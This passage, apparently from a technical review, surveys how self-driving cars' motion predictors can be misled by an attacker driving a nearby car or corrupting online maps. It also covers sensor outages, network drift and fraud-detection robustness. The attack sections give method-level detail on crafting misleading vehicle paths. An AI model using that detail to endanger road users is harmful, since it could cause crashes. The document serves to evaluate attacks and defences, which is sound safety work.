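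The forecast can still change how much danger the car faces. A detour from a freeway to city streets takes the car past more crossings, cyclists and parked cars, and motion prediction can fail at each one.

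## Attack experiments on predicting nearby road users

An attacker can mislead a self-driving car's motion prediction without breaking into any system, because the car's input includes the movements of nearby vehicles and the attacker can drive one of them. In many experiments, small changes to one vehicle's movements at least doubled the error in its predicted path. However, some of those changes were impossible for a real vehicle, and a larger error doesn't always put anyone in danger.

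### The graph around a vehicle

In an interaction graph, the nodes are the road users around a vehicle. Each node's features are the road user's positions over the last few seconds, often with its speed and heading. Many models connect road users that are within a set distance of each other. Lanes can form a second graph, in which each node is a short piece of lane and edges lead to the pieces a driver can reach from it.

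A driver who moves slightly off course changes the features of one node and possibly some edges. Suppose a model joins road users within 30 metres of each other, and a car is 30.4 metres from a cyclist. If the car moves half a metre closer, an edge appears, and the model starts using each one's movements to predict the other's. But drivers have much less freedom to change the graph than fraudsters do. A money mule can pay almost any account, while a car can only gain an edge by getting close to another road user, and it can't jump sideways. An attack that ignores the limits on acceleration and steering tests the model on movements that real cars can't make.

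Only some of the models in these experiments are GNNs. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the GNNs, Trajectron++ and GRIP++. Trajectron++ uses a recurrent network for each road user's past and a GNN for the interactions between road users. GRIP++ alternates graph operations with filters over time, much as Graph WaveNet does for road sensors. Of the other models, FQA is built on an LSTM, a network for sequences, and AgentFormer is a transformer.

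### Attacks on recorded traffic, 2022–2024

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked the prediction models FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ using recorded traffic from city streets (Apolloscape and nuScenes) and highways (NGSIM). The attacking car could deviate from its recorded path by up to one metre, which normally keeps it in its lane. The average displacement error (ADE) rose by 167%, and the final displacement error (FDE), the error at the last predicted moment, rose by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the prediction's average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane's width.

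The results behind those averages vary widely. For GRIP++ on highways, ADE rose from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, or 27%. For Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, it rose from 1.31 to 7.11 metres, or more than 440%. Without an attack, Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three models on every dataset, but under attack FQA was more accurate than Trajectron++ on two of them. FQA relies mainly on a car's last two positions, so changes to earlier positions hardly affect it.

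A single bad prediction lasts only until the next one, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to keep the predictions wrong for three seconds, which was harder. On Apolloscape, this longer attack raised ADE by 142%, compared with 239% when attacking a single prediction, and 22% of deviations exceeded half a lane, compared with 54%.

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared Trajectron++ with AgentFormer on 150 nuScenes scenes and reported that its attack raised general measures of error by more than 50% and "planning-aware" measures by 37%. Planning-aware measures give more weight to errors that would change the self-driving car's own plan, so the errors most relevant to that plan grew less. Yin and colleagues later tested an attack in which the car smoothly rejoins its original path, which raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% across GRIP++ and Trajectron++.

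These percentages are hard to compare because the three teams' starting errors differ widely, even though all three tested Trajectron++ on nuScenes with two seconds of past movement and six seconds of prediction. The table shows ADE in metres before and after each attack.

| Test | Without map data | With map data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.31 → 8.73 | 2.69 → 6.81 |
| Cao and colleagues | 2.10 → 3.58 | 1.88 → 3.20 |
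| Yin and colleagues | 3.84 → 7.31 | 1.99 → 5.34 |

Adding map data lowered the prediction error in all three tests, with and without an attack. But the attack added roughly as many metres of error with the map as without it, and in Zhang and colleagues' own test it added more (4.12 against 3.42). A map seems to make the model more accurate in general without giving it much protection, although Zhang and colleagues recommend map data as a way to make predictions less sensitive to attack.

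*DTP-Attack* (2026) covers a black-box attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded, not how large the prediction error was.

### What a real car could drive

Each team has criticised earlier attacks as unrealistic. Cao and colleagues found that 9–14% of the paths produced by the 2022 attack of Zhang and colleagues required sharper turns than a car can make. When they corrected the attack's limits, it almost stopped working, and the ADE of Trajectron++ with a map rose only from 1.88 to 1.93 metres. Their own attack stayed within the limits and still raised the ADE to 3.20 metres.

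They achieved this by changing the car's acceleration and steering instead of its recorded positions. In a simple model of a car, speed v and heading θ then follow from the acceleration a and the curvature κ (one divided by the turning radius):

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

Changing positions directly can imply unrealistic accelerations. If an attacker shifts one recorded position forward by 20 centimetres and leaves the neighbouring positions unchanged, the implied acceleration at that point changes by 2 × 0.2 / Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. With positions half a second apart, as in nuScenes, the change is 1.6 m/s², which any car can manage. With positions a tenth of a second apart, it is 40 m/s², about four times the limit Cao and colleagues give for a top sports car.

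Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), at Delft University of Technology, tested Trajectron++ on data from a driving simulator, in which sixteen people made 1,024 left turns across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. The model had to predict the turning car's path over the next 1.2 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues at Delft also required the other driver's future path to stay close to the original turn. Without this constraint, a driver who plans to turn left might approach the junction in a way that makes the self-driving car predict otherwise, but that also leaves the driver going too fast or badly placed to turn. The driver then won't turn left, and the supposedly wrong prediction is right. Gosch and colleagues raised the same problem for graphs in general.

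| Limits on the attack | ADE | Average acceleration in the altered past |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions may move, within 0.9 m | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Limits from the 2022 attack | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Realistic acceleration and steering | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, with a realistic future path | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Most of the added prediction error disappeared once the attacker had to drive a real car. ADE still rose from 0.115 to 0.250 metres. This is a 117% increase, almost the same percentage as in *SA-Attack*, but less than 14 centimetres. Under the same constraints, an attack aimed at the final position instead of the whole path raised ADE to 0.581 metres, so the search aimed directly at ADE had missed a more harmful path.

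Results on roundabouts are far worse. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo et al., 2026) applied the same kind of constrained attack to recordings from German roundabouts. With changes of at most 0.25 metres, Trajectron++'s ADE rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, while that of ADAPT, a second predictor, rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. A developer who compared the two models on ordinary roundabout traffic would have chosen Trajectron++, which was much worse under attack. Realistic limits therefore don't make an attack harmless, and a result for one model at one kind of junction doesn't reliably predict results for other models or junctions.

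### How much the graph contributes

Motion prediction seems to depend much less on the edges of its graph than traffic forecasting does, where a false reading spreads along the edges to nearby sensors. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the scene, the error under attack barely changed. The attacking car's own past movement determined most of the prediction.

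Cao and colleagues measured how an attack by one car affected predictions for other road users. During the attack, the ADE for these road users was 1.98 metres with Trajectron++ and 2.03 metres with AgentFormer. Without an attack, the versions of these models with maps had overall errors of 1.88 and 1.83 metres. The effect on an individual car can be larger than the average, and in one of the paper's examples, the attacker's movements changed another car's predicted right turn into a left turn.

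Replacing the GNN with another kind of network would therefore probably not solve the problem. Baidu's Apollo 6.0 driving software predicts paths with an LSTM, and in a simulator Zhang and colleagues made it brake for a lane change that never happened. None of these experiments separately measured the effect of small movements that add or remove an edge in the graph, so GNNs could still have a weakness specific to the graph.

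### From a wrong path to a crash

ADE treats an error of 1.5 metres toward the self-driving car's lane the same as an error of 1.5 metres away from it, although only the first looks like a car cutting in. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a car was driving alongside and the attack increased the average sideways error toward the self-driving car from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. That is below the 1.85 metres they treat as likely to matter, yet the predicted path crossed the self-driving car's lane, and the planning rules required braking at 12 m/s², which few cars can do.

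The planner's rules matter as much as the prediction. To lose a speed difference Δv within a distance d, a car has to brake at

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and a car in the next lane is 10 metres ahead at 12 m/s. The software wrongly predicts that this car will cut in. If the self-driving car slows only enough to match the other car's speed before the gap closes, it brakes gently, at 3² / 20 = 0.45 m/s². If it stops before the point where the two paths are predicted to cross, 15 metres ahead, it must brake at 15² / 30 = 7.5 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road.

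The second planner endangers people in the car behind. Suppose that car is following 15 metres back at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. It will hit the stopped self-driving car at about 38 km/h. But if the false prediction disappears after half a second, the self-driving car will have slowed only to 11.25 m/s. If it then holds that speed, the driver behind has almost four more seconds before the gap closes.

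An attack can also hide a real cut-in. In another of the 2022 cases, the self-driving car recognised a lane change 2.5 seconds late. The next table applies that delay to the same example, assuming that the other car enters the lane immediately and the self-driving car keeps its speed until its prediction is correct.

| Speed of the car cutting in | Braking needed with a timely prediction | Braking needed 2.5 seconds later |
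|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 0.45 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 7 m/s | 3.2 m/s² | Too late, contact after 1.25 seconds |

The delay makes the ride somewhat less comfortable with the faster car, but with the slower one it causes a crash unless a separate emergency system brakes for that car, which the sensors can already detect.

Cao and colleagues connected the attacked predictors to two simulated planners and counted the results in 150 scenes. One planner follows fixed rules and keeps to the middle of its lane, and the other chooses among several possible paths.

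| Planner | Collisions, one six-second plan | Collisions, new plan every half-second | Left the road, one plan | Left the road, new plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 26 | 12 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Choice of paths | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

Frequent replanning roughly halved the worst figures, even though the attacker tried to mislead several predictions in a row. The planner that could swerve had fewer collisions but often left the road. The paper gives no counts for the same planners without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these failures the attack caused. The counts are probably too high, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't brake or steer to avoid a collision.

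Schumann and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, a collision with hardly any change in ADE. They looked for paths on which the turning car would hit the self-driving car while the model still expected a harmless turn. They found such a path in 72% of cases, while only about 2% of the model's predicted paths showed a collision. ADE stayed near 0.11 metres because they measured it against the original, harmless path. They had chosen a moment when the self-driving car had only 1.2 seconds left and could barely stop in time even with a correct prediction.

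This is probably not a fault in the model. In these runs, the attack moved the turning car's past positions by less than 8 centimetres, and the car's future path didn't have to stay close to the original. Any driver can start a normal turn and then slow down in front of oncoming traffic, and nothing in the driver's earlier movements would reveal this in advance. A planner can protect against this only by keeping enough distance to avoid a collision if the prediction is wrong.

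### Defences and their costs

The simplest defences try to make a model less sensitive to jerky movements. Zhang and colleagues added random variations to the training data and smoothed each path by averaging neighbouring positions. Together, these changes cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. Since the attack had more than tripled ADE on the same data, a 26% cut would still leave ADE at about two and a half times its normal level.

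Smoothing without retraining was a worse trade-off, because it cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%. The team then smoothed only the paths that a detector flagged for uneven acceleration. This raised the normal error by only 6% and cut the error under attack by nearly as much as before. But the detector also flagged 27% of normal paths, so with 20 ordinary cars nearby it would wrongly flag about five. None of these measures helped with the hidden lane change, because the attacking car moved smoothly.

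Adversarial training has a similar cost. Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on their own attack, which lowered its ADE under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. They report a 54% gain in robustness, apparently because training removed 54% of the 1.56 metres that the attack had added. The share of predictions that leave the road shows the drawback:

| AgentFormer | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
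| Ordinary training | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial training | 8.1% | 8.9% |

By this measure, a car would have to be under attack about 70% of the time for the training to do more good than harm. Training on the less realistic 2022 attack gave even worse results, with 10.2% of predictions leaving the road in normal traffic and 13.8% under the stronger attack.

Randomized smoothing, the method behind the certificates for pedestrians, needs no retraining. In their 2026 test, Schumann and colleagues measured only its effect on the average error. They averaged the predictions for 20 noisy copies of a car's past movements, adding the noise either to positions or to acceleration and steering. For each model, one setting lowered the error in every attack they tried. The table gives each model's ADE in metres without smoothing and with that setting.

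| Model and data | No attack | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.473 → 0.471 | 2.057 → 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 → 0.341 | 6.335 → 2.708 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.169 → 1.164 | 2.952 → 1.428 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 → 0.494 | 0.747 → 0.569 |

For ADAPT, smoothing looks like a good defence with no loss of accuracy. For Trajectron++, it did almost nothing on left turns. On roundabouts, it removed more than half of the error under attack but tripled the error in normal traffic. Training the model with the noise reduced the roundabout error under attack further, to 1.104 metres with the same amount of noise on acceleration and steering, but every smoothed version of Trajectron++ had an error of at least 0.300 metres in normal roundabout traffic. The abstract's claim that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy is therefore too strong.

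With a bad setting, smoothing can also increase the error. Without retraining, heavy noise on acceleration and steering raised Trajectron++'s error under the smallest roundabout attack from 4.989 to 10.604 metres. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker could adapt to the smoothing, and an attacker who adapted might do more damage. The team says the method needs little computation, but a car that predicts ten times a second would have to run the model 200 times a second.

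### Changing the road

All of these attacks change how a car moves. Fewer tests change the road. *Stay on Track* (2023) uses a benchmark that adds bends to the road in front of a recorded car and keeps its past movements and the road behind it unchanged. In 60% of the scenes, such a change could make predictors fail, typically by predicting that the car would continue its past motion off the road. To address this, the paper expresses positions as a distance along the lane and a distance to the side of it, which cut off-road predictions by more than 90%.

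Some cars construct their map from camera images while driving, and an attacker may be able to corrupt that map. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), no earlier research had examined physical attacks on such systems. *TwinIR* (2026) describes two possible consequences. A curved road boundary can appear straight, so that a valid turn vanishes from the map, or a turn can appear too early, so that the planned path crosses the real edge of the road. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) covers missing boundaries, which could let a planner route the car into opposing traffic, and invented boundaries, which could make the car brake hard.

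The attacks in these three papers target the software that draws the map, not the model that predicts other road users. If a predictor builds its lane graph from an attacked map that is missing a turn, the graph will lack the corresponding edge, and the predictor may rule out that turn even when the car ahead is about to make it. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports that training on altered maps makes predictors more robust to such changes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a broader survey, also lists an attack that corrupts a predictor's map directly.

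The experiments on moving cars described here used recorded traffic or simulators, and none put an attacking car on a real road with a self-driving one. On a real road, the self-driving car has to measure the attacker's position with its own sensors, and errors of 10 or 20 centimetres could hide the small deviations that some attacks depend on. These errors could also make a normal driver's recorded path look jerky, and the detector that Zhang and colleagues tested already flags more than a quarter of normal paths.

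## Tests with missing, outdated or shifted data

Even without an attack, a graph model can fail because data are missing, because its graph is out of date (for example, it lacks newly opened roads), or because behaviour has changed since training. Depending on the cause, an operator can fill in the missing data, update the graph or retrain the model.

### Silent road sensors

*A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues, 2026) trained four forecasters on complete data, then removed sensors from the input without retraining. It used two Californian highway datasets, PEMS04 with 307 sensors and PEMS08 with 170. Both record flow, speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor).

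DCRNN combines a GNN with a recurrent network, and D2STGNN is a GNN that learns changing links between sensors. Trafformer is a transformer, and Mamba4Traffic is a state-space model, another kind of network for sequences. Five of the six researchers also developed Mamba4Traffic.

The table gives average errors in standard deviations of the measured quantity, so that the three measurements can be compared. Hamad and colleagues call a forecaster unusable once its error exceeds 10% of the average value, a limit they take from a guide for US highway operators. That limit equals 0.33 standard deviations on PEMS04 and 0.42 on PEMS08.

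| Forecaster | PEMS04 error with 0%, 10% and 20% missing | Unusable from | PEMS08 error with 0%, 10% and 20% missing | Unusable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCRNN | 0.218, 0.408, 0.589 | 6% | 0.229, 0.433, 0.644 | 9% |
| D2STGNN | 0.159, 0.666, 1.347 | 4% | 0.158, 0.391, 0.572 | 11% |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167, 0.320, 0.466 | 11% | 0.164, 0.316, 0.487 | 16% |
| Trafformer | 0.229, 0.412, 0.529 | 4% | 0.259, 0.394, 0.485 | 12% |

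D2STGNN was the most accurate forecaster on both traffic networks, PEMS04 and PEMS08, when every sensor worked. When a tenth of the PEMS04 sensors were missing, its error quadrupled and it became the least accurate. Averaged over sensor losses of 0–35%, with more weight on small losses, its error was 4.84 times its normal level on PEMS04 and 2.40 times on PEMS08. Trafformer, the least accurate model when every sensor worked, had errors of 1.78 and 1.48 times its normal level. Hamad and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models often degrade most sharply.

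Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and Mamba4Traffic is a partial exception, since it was almost as accurate as D2STGNN and degraded much less. Ratios also make a model that starts with a large error look more robust. Losing 10% of the sensors on PEMS04 added 0.183 to Trafformer's error and only 0.153 to Mamba4Traffic's, although Trafformer has the better ratio. An operator should compare the errors themselves at the levels of sensor loss that are normal for the network.

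Operators can count outages, but nobody knows how often an attack will come, so attack tests can't support this kind of comparison. Suppose a network either works fully or has 10% of its sensors missing. On PEMS04, D2STGNN is the better choice only if such outages take up less than 2.3% of the time, or about half an hour a day. On PEMS08, the threshold is 7.4%, or a little under two hours a day.

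These figures probably overstate the harm from missing data. The test replaced each missing sensor's readings with zeros for the whole hour of input. The average speed on PEMS04 is 63 mph and the lowest is 3 mph, so a zero looks like a standstill, slower than any traffic in the data. Hamad and colleagues chose zeros because many outages appear that way in the Californian archive, and they left out sensors that freeze at one value or read too high. A model that received a separate signal for "no data" might do much better.

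The 10% limit is also less strict than it seems because it averages over the three measurements. Speeds vary little around their mean, so 10% of the average speed on PEMS04 is 0.77 standard deviations, while 10% of the average occupancy is only 0.11 standard deviations. Based on a calculation from the published averages, all four forecasters exceed the occupancy limit on both networks even with no failed sensors.

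#### Does training against attacks help?

Adversarial training removed most of the average damage in the attack experiments through 2023. In *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, Lin, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also protects against outages, using the same two highway networks. Their forecaster, TSFusion, combines message passing between nearby sensors with a transformer that can link distant ones. They exposed it to random noise, to attacks, and to the loss of 10%, 30% and 50% of the sensors' data, which they also replaced with zeros.

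Adversarial training slightly reduced the error under random noise. With missing data, it made almost no difference, and Lin and colleagues report no significant evidence that it helps. They give these results only as charts, so small differences are hard to judge. The lack of a clear benefit with missing data is plausible, because adversarial training usually prepares a model for limited changes in many readings, while a dead sensor causes a very large change in one.

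Lin and colleagues also excluded atypical traffic by using only data from workdays. Their results therefore don't show how well TSFusion performs during an outage on a holiday, when the remaining readings are unusual too.

### When to switch to something simpler

When a model loses its data, an operator could instead ignore every sensor and always forecast one fixed number for each measurement, its long-run average. In the units of the table above, the error of this forecast is at most about 1, because the average distance from a mean can't exceed the standard deviation. On PEMS04, D2STGNN's error passes 1 when about 15% of sensors are missing. Beyond that point, the long-run average would be at least as accurate as D2STGNN. The other three forecasters' errors reach 1 when 44–55% of sensors are missing.

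A better fallback is the historical average for the same time of day, which needs no live readings, so a sensor outage can't make it worse. In tests by Lin and colleagues on the PEMS04 network, its error was 36.5. The error of STGCN, an ordinary graph forecaster, was 9.0 at 15 minutes ahead and 12.9 at 45 minutes. STGCN's error would have to roughly quadruple at 15 minutes, or triple at 45, before the historical average became more accurate.

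For short outages, an operator can instead repeat each sensor's last valid reading. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's average error is 2 mph when every sensor works and grows by 2 mph for each 10% of sensors lost, roughly the rate at which Mamba4Traffic's error grew. Suppose also that repeating the last reading gives an error of 3.5 mph at a working sensor. At a failed sensor, the error is 6 mph when the reading is an hour old and 12 mph when it is three hours old.

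| Sensors missing | Model | Last reading, just after failure | Last reading, after one hour | Last reading, after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 mph | 3.5 mph | 3.5 mph | 3.5 mph |
| 5% | 3.0 mph | 3.5 mph | 3.6 mph | 3.9 mph |
| 10% | 4.0 mph | 3.5 mph | 3.8 mph | 4.4 mph |
| 15% | 5.0 mph | 3.5 mph | 3.9 mph | 4.8 mph |
| 20% | 6.0 mph | 3.5 mph | 4.0 mph | 5.2 mph |

If p is the share of sensors missing and a is the fallback's error at those sensors, the two methods are equally good when

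$$2 + 20p = 3.5(1-p) + ap \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1.5}{23.5 - a}$$

The operator should therefore switch when 7.5% of sensors are lost just after the failure, 8.6% after an hour and 13% after three hours. If the historical average is off by 7 mph, it becomes the better substitute for a failed sensor between one and three hours after the failure, and the switching point stays at 9.1% from then on. A slightly lower threshold for switching back, such as 6%, would keep the forecasts from alternating between methods whenever one sensor fails or recovers.

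An operator would have to measure these errors on past data. Using the last reading works poorly at the start of rush hour but well at three in the morning, so the threshold should probably depend on the time of day.

### Neighbours that fail together

Hamad and colleagues chose the missing sensors at random. They note that real outages can cluster but leave such outages to later work. Random removal is a mild test for a GNN because a missing sensor usually still has working neighbours, and the model can use their data to estimate the missing readings.

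On a road with 300 sensors in a row, a GNN with three layers can pass information across three links. If 10% of the sensors fail at random, the probability that a given sensor and its three nearest neighbours on each side all fail is about 0.1⁷, so the expected number of such sensors is about 0.00003. If the 30 failed sensors instead form one stretch because they share a broken cable, 24 of them have no working sensor within three links. Both cases count as "10% missing", but in the second the model has no live data to draw on for most of the failed sensors.

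A switching rule based on the whole network would also miss a smaller cluster. If ten neighbouring sensors fail, only 3.3% of the network is missing, so the operator in the example above would keep using the model, even though the forecasts for four of those ten sensors would have no live data within reach. Counting the missing sensors within each forecast's neighbourhood and switching only the affected stretch is safer, and it keeps the more accurate model running everywhere else.

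### Road networks that outgrow their models

Sensor networks also change permanently. *EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of sensors in nine Californian highway districts had grown by up to about 95 times over the years covered by its data, while some older sensors had disappeared. A forecasting model trained on the old network has no information about the new sensors, and what it learned about the surviving ones may be out of date.

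The team compared forecasting models trained in the target year with ones trained five years earlier. The older versions of STAEFormer, a transformer that stores a learned description of each sensor, had 17.7% higher error. This increase is smaller than in the earlier test, where losing a tenth of the sensors raised error by at least 52%, but the two studies used different models and data.

Both the old and the new forecasters behind the 17.7% figure also had a calibrator, a small formula for each sensor that continually corrects its forecasts using recent errors, so the figure is not the error of an old model left unchanged. In a separate test with yearly models, Yin and colleagues found that this correction accounted for most of their method's improvement over unchanged models. The correction always lags a little because the error of a one-hour forecast is unknown until the hour has passed.

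EvoST then updates only the network's learned descriptions of the sensors. This cut the remaining gap from 17.7% to 2.5%, and the resulting error was only 0.7% higher than after retraining every parameter on the same recent data. The method closed 88% of the gap for Graph WaveNet and 67% for STID, a simpler network. In Graph WaveNet, the descriptions also determine the learned links between sensors, so updating them changes part of the graph.

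A new sensor has too little history for its own description, so EvoST compares the sensor's first readings with those of established sensors and averages the descriptions of the five most similar ones. It replaces this estimate once enough data have arrived. Apparently, most of what the forecaster learned about traffic in general remains valid for years, and mainly what it learned about particular places goes out of date.

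But the updates rely on recent readings being correct. EvoST ignores readings of zero when it refits the descriptions, which removes the most obvious failures. The model would still learn a false pattern from a sensor that was stuck at a believable value or spoofed by an attacker, so an operator should check sensors before each refit.

### Gaps in account records

Bank data also has missing values. Ahmad and Deodhar, for example, dropped a mostly empty column of internet addresses. Dropping a column is safe but discards the information in its remaining entries.

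In *A Novel Graph Fraud Detector via Grouped Attribute Completion*, Wu and Yuan (2026) instead estimate each missing value from the node's neighbours. Their model divides the neighbours into known fraudsters, known honest users and unlabelled users, and learns how much weight to give each group. A simple average over all neighbours would give a fraudster with many honest contacts values that look honest.

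In the Amazon and Yelp review graphs, 20–70% of the feature values were deleted at random. The table gives the AUC with 40% of the values missing. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network without links replaces each missing value with zero.

| Detector | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.744 | 0.519 |
| GCN | 0.842 | 0.552 |
| Neural network without links | 0.865 | 0.617 |
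| CARE-GNN | 0.877 | 0.645 |
| Wu and Yuan's method | 0.909 | 0.669 |

On both graphs, the network that ignored all links beat six of the nine existing graph detectors in the comparison. Message passing in these detectors may have spread the effect of the missing data to neighbouring nodes. But the paper reports no results on complete data, where these detectors may have been just as weak.

Wu and Yuan also used the same pattern of gaps in training and testing, so every detector could adapt to it. A bank faces a harder problem when a field that was always full goes blank, perhaps because a supplier's data feed has failed. Such a failure would also empty the field for many connected customers at once, leaving no neighbours with values to estimate it from. Gaps on a bank's forms are also rarely random. A criminal may leave out an employer's name on purpose, and the blank is then evidence that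 a plausible estimate would hide.

### After a dark market closed

The best-known example of changed behaviour comes from Bitcoin. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released a graph of 203,769 transactions from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Each edge represents a flow of money from one transaction to the next. Elliptic had classified 4,545 transactions as illicit, including scams and ransomware payments, and 42,019 as licit. The data form 49 snapshots about two weeks apart, each covering less than three hours, with no edges between snapshots.

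The team trained the models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. They scored each model by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.788. A GCN scored 0.628, and a version that also fed the original features directly into its last layer scored 0.705.

A dark market (an online marketplace for illegal goods) suddenly closed at snapshot 43. According to *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), all the methods performed poorly afterwards. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, repeated the test and found the same collapse in a random forest, a GNN and a neural network without edges. An average over all 15 test snapshots hides this collapse because the models still worked fairly well in the first eight.

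#### Fewer crimes or different ones

The 2025 review attributes the collapse to a sudden change in the features of illicit transactions, but Maganti argues that the features changed little and that the important change was a fall in the share of illicit transactions, from 11.1% of labelled transactions at snapshot 42 to 1.8% at snapshot 43 and 0.3% at snapshot 46.

A falling share does lower F1, because false alarms continue while there are fewer crimes to catch. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. The random forest of Weber and colleagues had a recall of 67% and a precision of 95.6%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. If both its recall and its false-positive rate had stayed the same, the results would have been:

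| Snapshot | Illicit | Licit | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 116 | 929 | 0.79 |
| 43 | 18 | 979 | 0.75 |
| 46 | 3 | 957 | 0.58 |

The drop from 0.79 to 0.75 is too small to call a collapse. Maganti also writes that recall fell, but a falling share of illicit transactions can't lower recall. If the remaining criminals had behaved as before, a fixed model would have caught the same proportion of them. The review's explanation is therefore more convincing. Maganti's evidence for stable features compares whole snapshots, in which illicit transactions are so rare that a change in them would barely change the result.

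The share of transactions that are illicit still matters for setting thresholds. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) notes that this share fell from 14.3% in the early Elliptic data to 5.3% later, and that the best threshold depends on it. Suppose that half of the transactions given a score of 50% were illicit when the overall share was 11.6%, as in the training data. If the overall share falls to 1.8% and nothing else changes, only about 12% of transactions with that score will be illicit. A bank that kept blocking at 50% would stop many more honest payments than it intended.

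#### What stricter tests found

Maganti mainly wanted to check whether GNNs perform as well on this dataset as their reputation suggests. Maganti hid all later transactions during training and repeated each run ten times. The random forest reached an F1 of 0.821, GraphSAGE 0.689, a neural network without edges 0.549 and a GCN 0.503.

Maganti presents this as overturning a consensus in favour of GNNs, but the original paper's abstract already reported that the random forest did best. Its table gives the forest's score as 0.788, not 0.64 as Maganti states. Maganti also suggests that earlier GNNs benefited from seeing the test period's graph during training. This can't explain high published scores, because seeing that graph lowered GraphSAGE's score from 0.689 to 0.294 in Maganti's own comparison.

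In another of Maganti's experiments, randomly shuffled edges gave a higher F1 than the real ones (0.380 against 0.290). The 0.290 is close to GraphSAGE's score in the weaker training set-up, so the result may not apply to a well-trained model. In the strict test, GraphSAGE clearly beat the network without edges. The winning forest also used the graph, since nearly half of its features summarise neighbouring transactions. Removing such summaries lowered the forest's score in the 2019 study from 0.788 to 0.694. Connections between transactions seem useful here, but fixed summaries made better use of them than message passing did.

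Even a strict split by time may overstate performance. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) warns that some of Elliptic's original features leak information through summaries of Bitcoin addresses. It cites an average precision of 0.54 for a random forest under a strict split, and attributes nearly all of it to the original features. Maganti's networks had another advantage, because training stopped when their score on the test period stopped improving. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) avoids this by tuning on snapshots 35 to 41 and testing only from snapshot 42 onward, almost exactly where the collapse begins.

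A bank would have to notice such a collapse before it could respond by retraining its detector. Snapshot 46 contains only three known illicit transactions among 960. A detector that misses half of all illicit transactions would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three, and an investigator might need months to confirm that those three were illicit.

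## What deployed systems and incident reports show

The experiments described so far used changes that researchers chose. Records from payment companies, banks and robotaxi fleets show which changes happen in practice, but rarely identify the kind of model in use.

### Fraudsters who look like honest customers

*Grad* used data from Tencent, the company that runs WeChat Pay. The data cover 441,640 users and 110 million related transactions, and about 0.33% of the users were fraudsters. By the researchers' measure, the fraudsters were 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% in the Amazon review data.

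The researchers call this "adaptive camouflage" and say that fraudsters build up an ordinary payment history and commit fraud rarely, at random times. The comparison with Amazon is rough because one dataset describes payments and the other reviews, and the paper's main text gives no formula for the similarity. Imitation may be only part of the explanation. WeChat Pay's rules and blacklists block the obvious fraudsters first, so those who remain may resemble honest users without imitating them. A thief who takes over an honest customer's account also gets its genuine history.

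The table gives each detector's AUC, in percent, on 4,371 expert-labelled users and on the full dataset. The support vector machine (an older method) and the plain neural network ignore links between users.

| Detector | Labelled users | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| Neural network without links | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| GCN | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| CARE-GNN | 82.4 | Ran out of memory |
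| Grad without its generated links | 90.7 | 77.1 |
| Grad | 92.0 | 94.3 |

On the full dataset, the GCN did worse than both methods that ignored links. This is consistent with fraudsters having diluted their scores with honest contacts, though the models also had very few labels to learn from. CARE-GNN, which Dou and colleagues designed to filter out such contacts, did worse than the support vector machine even on the labelled users.

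Grad avoids relying on links that fraudsters choose, such as payments. It divides users at random into groups of 32 and generates new links within each group, mostly between users whom a separately trained network classifies as similar. Fraudsters can't choose these links directly, but they may be able to influence them, because the network measures similarity from records of users' own behaviour. The method was not tested against an attacker who knew how it worked.

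The paper doesn't report how long the live test on WeChat Pay ran or whether Grad permanently replaced the older graph models afterward.

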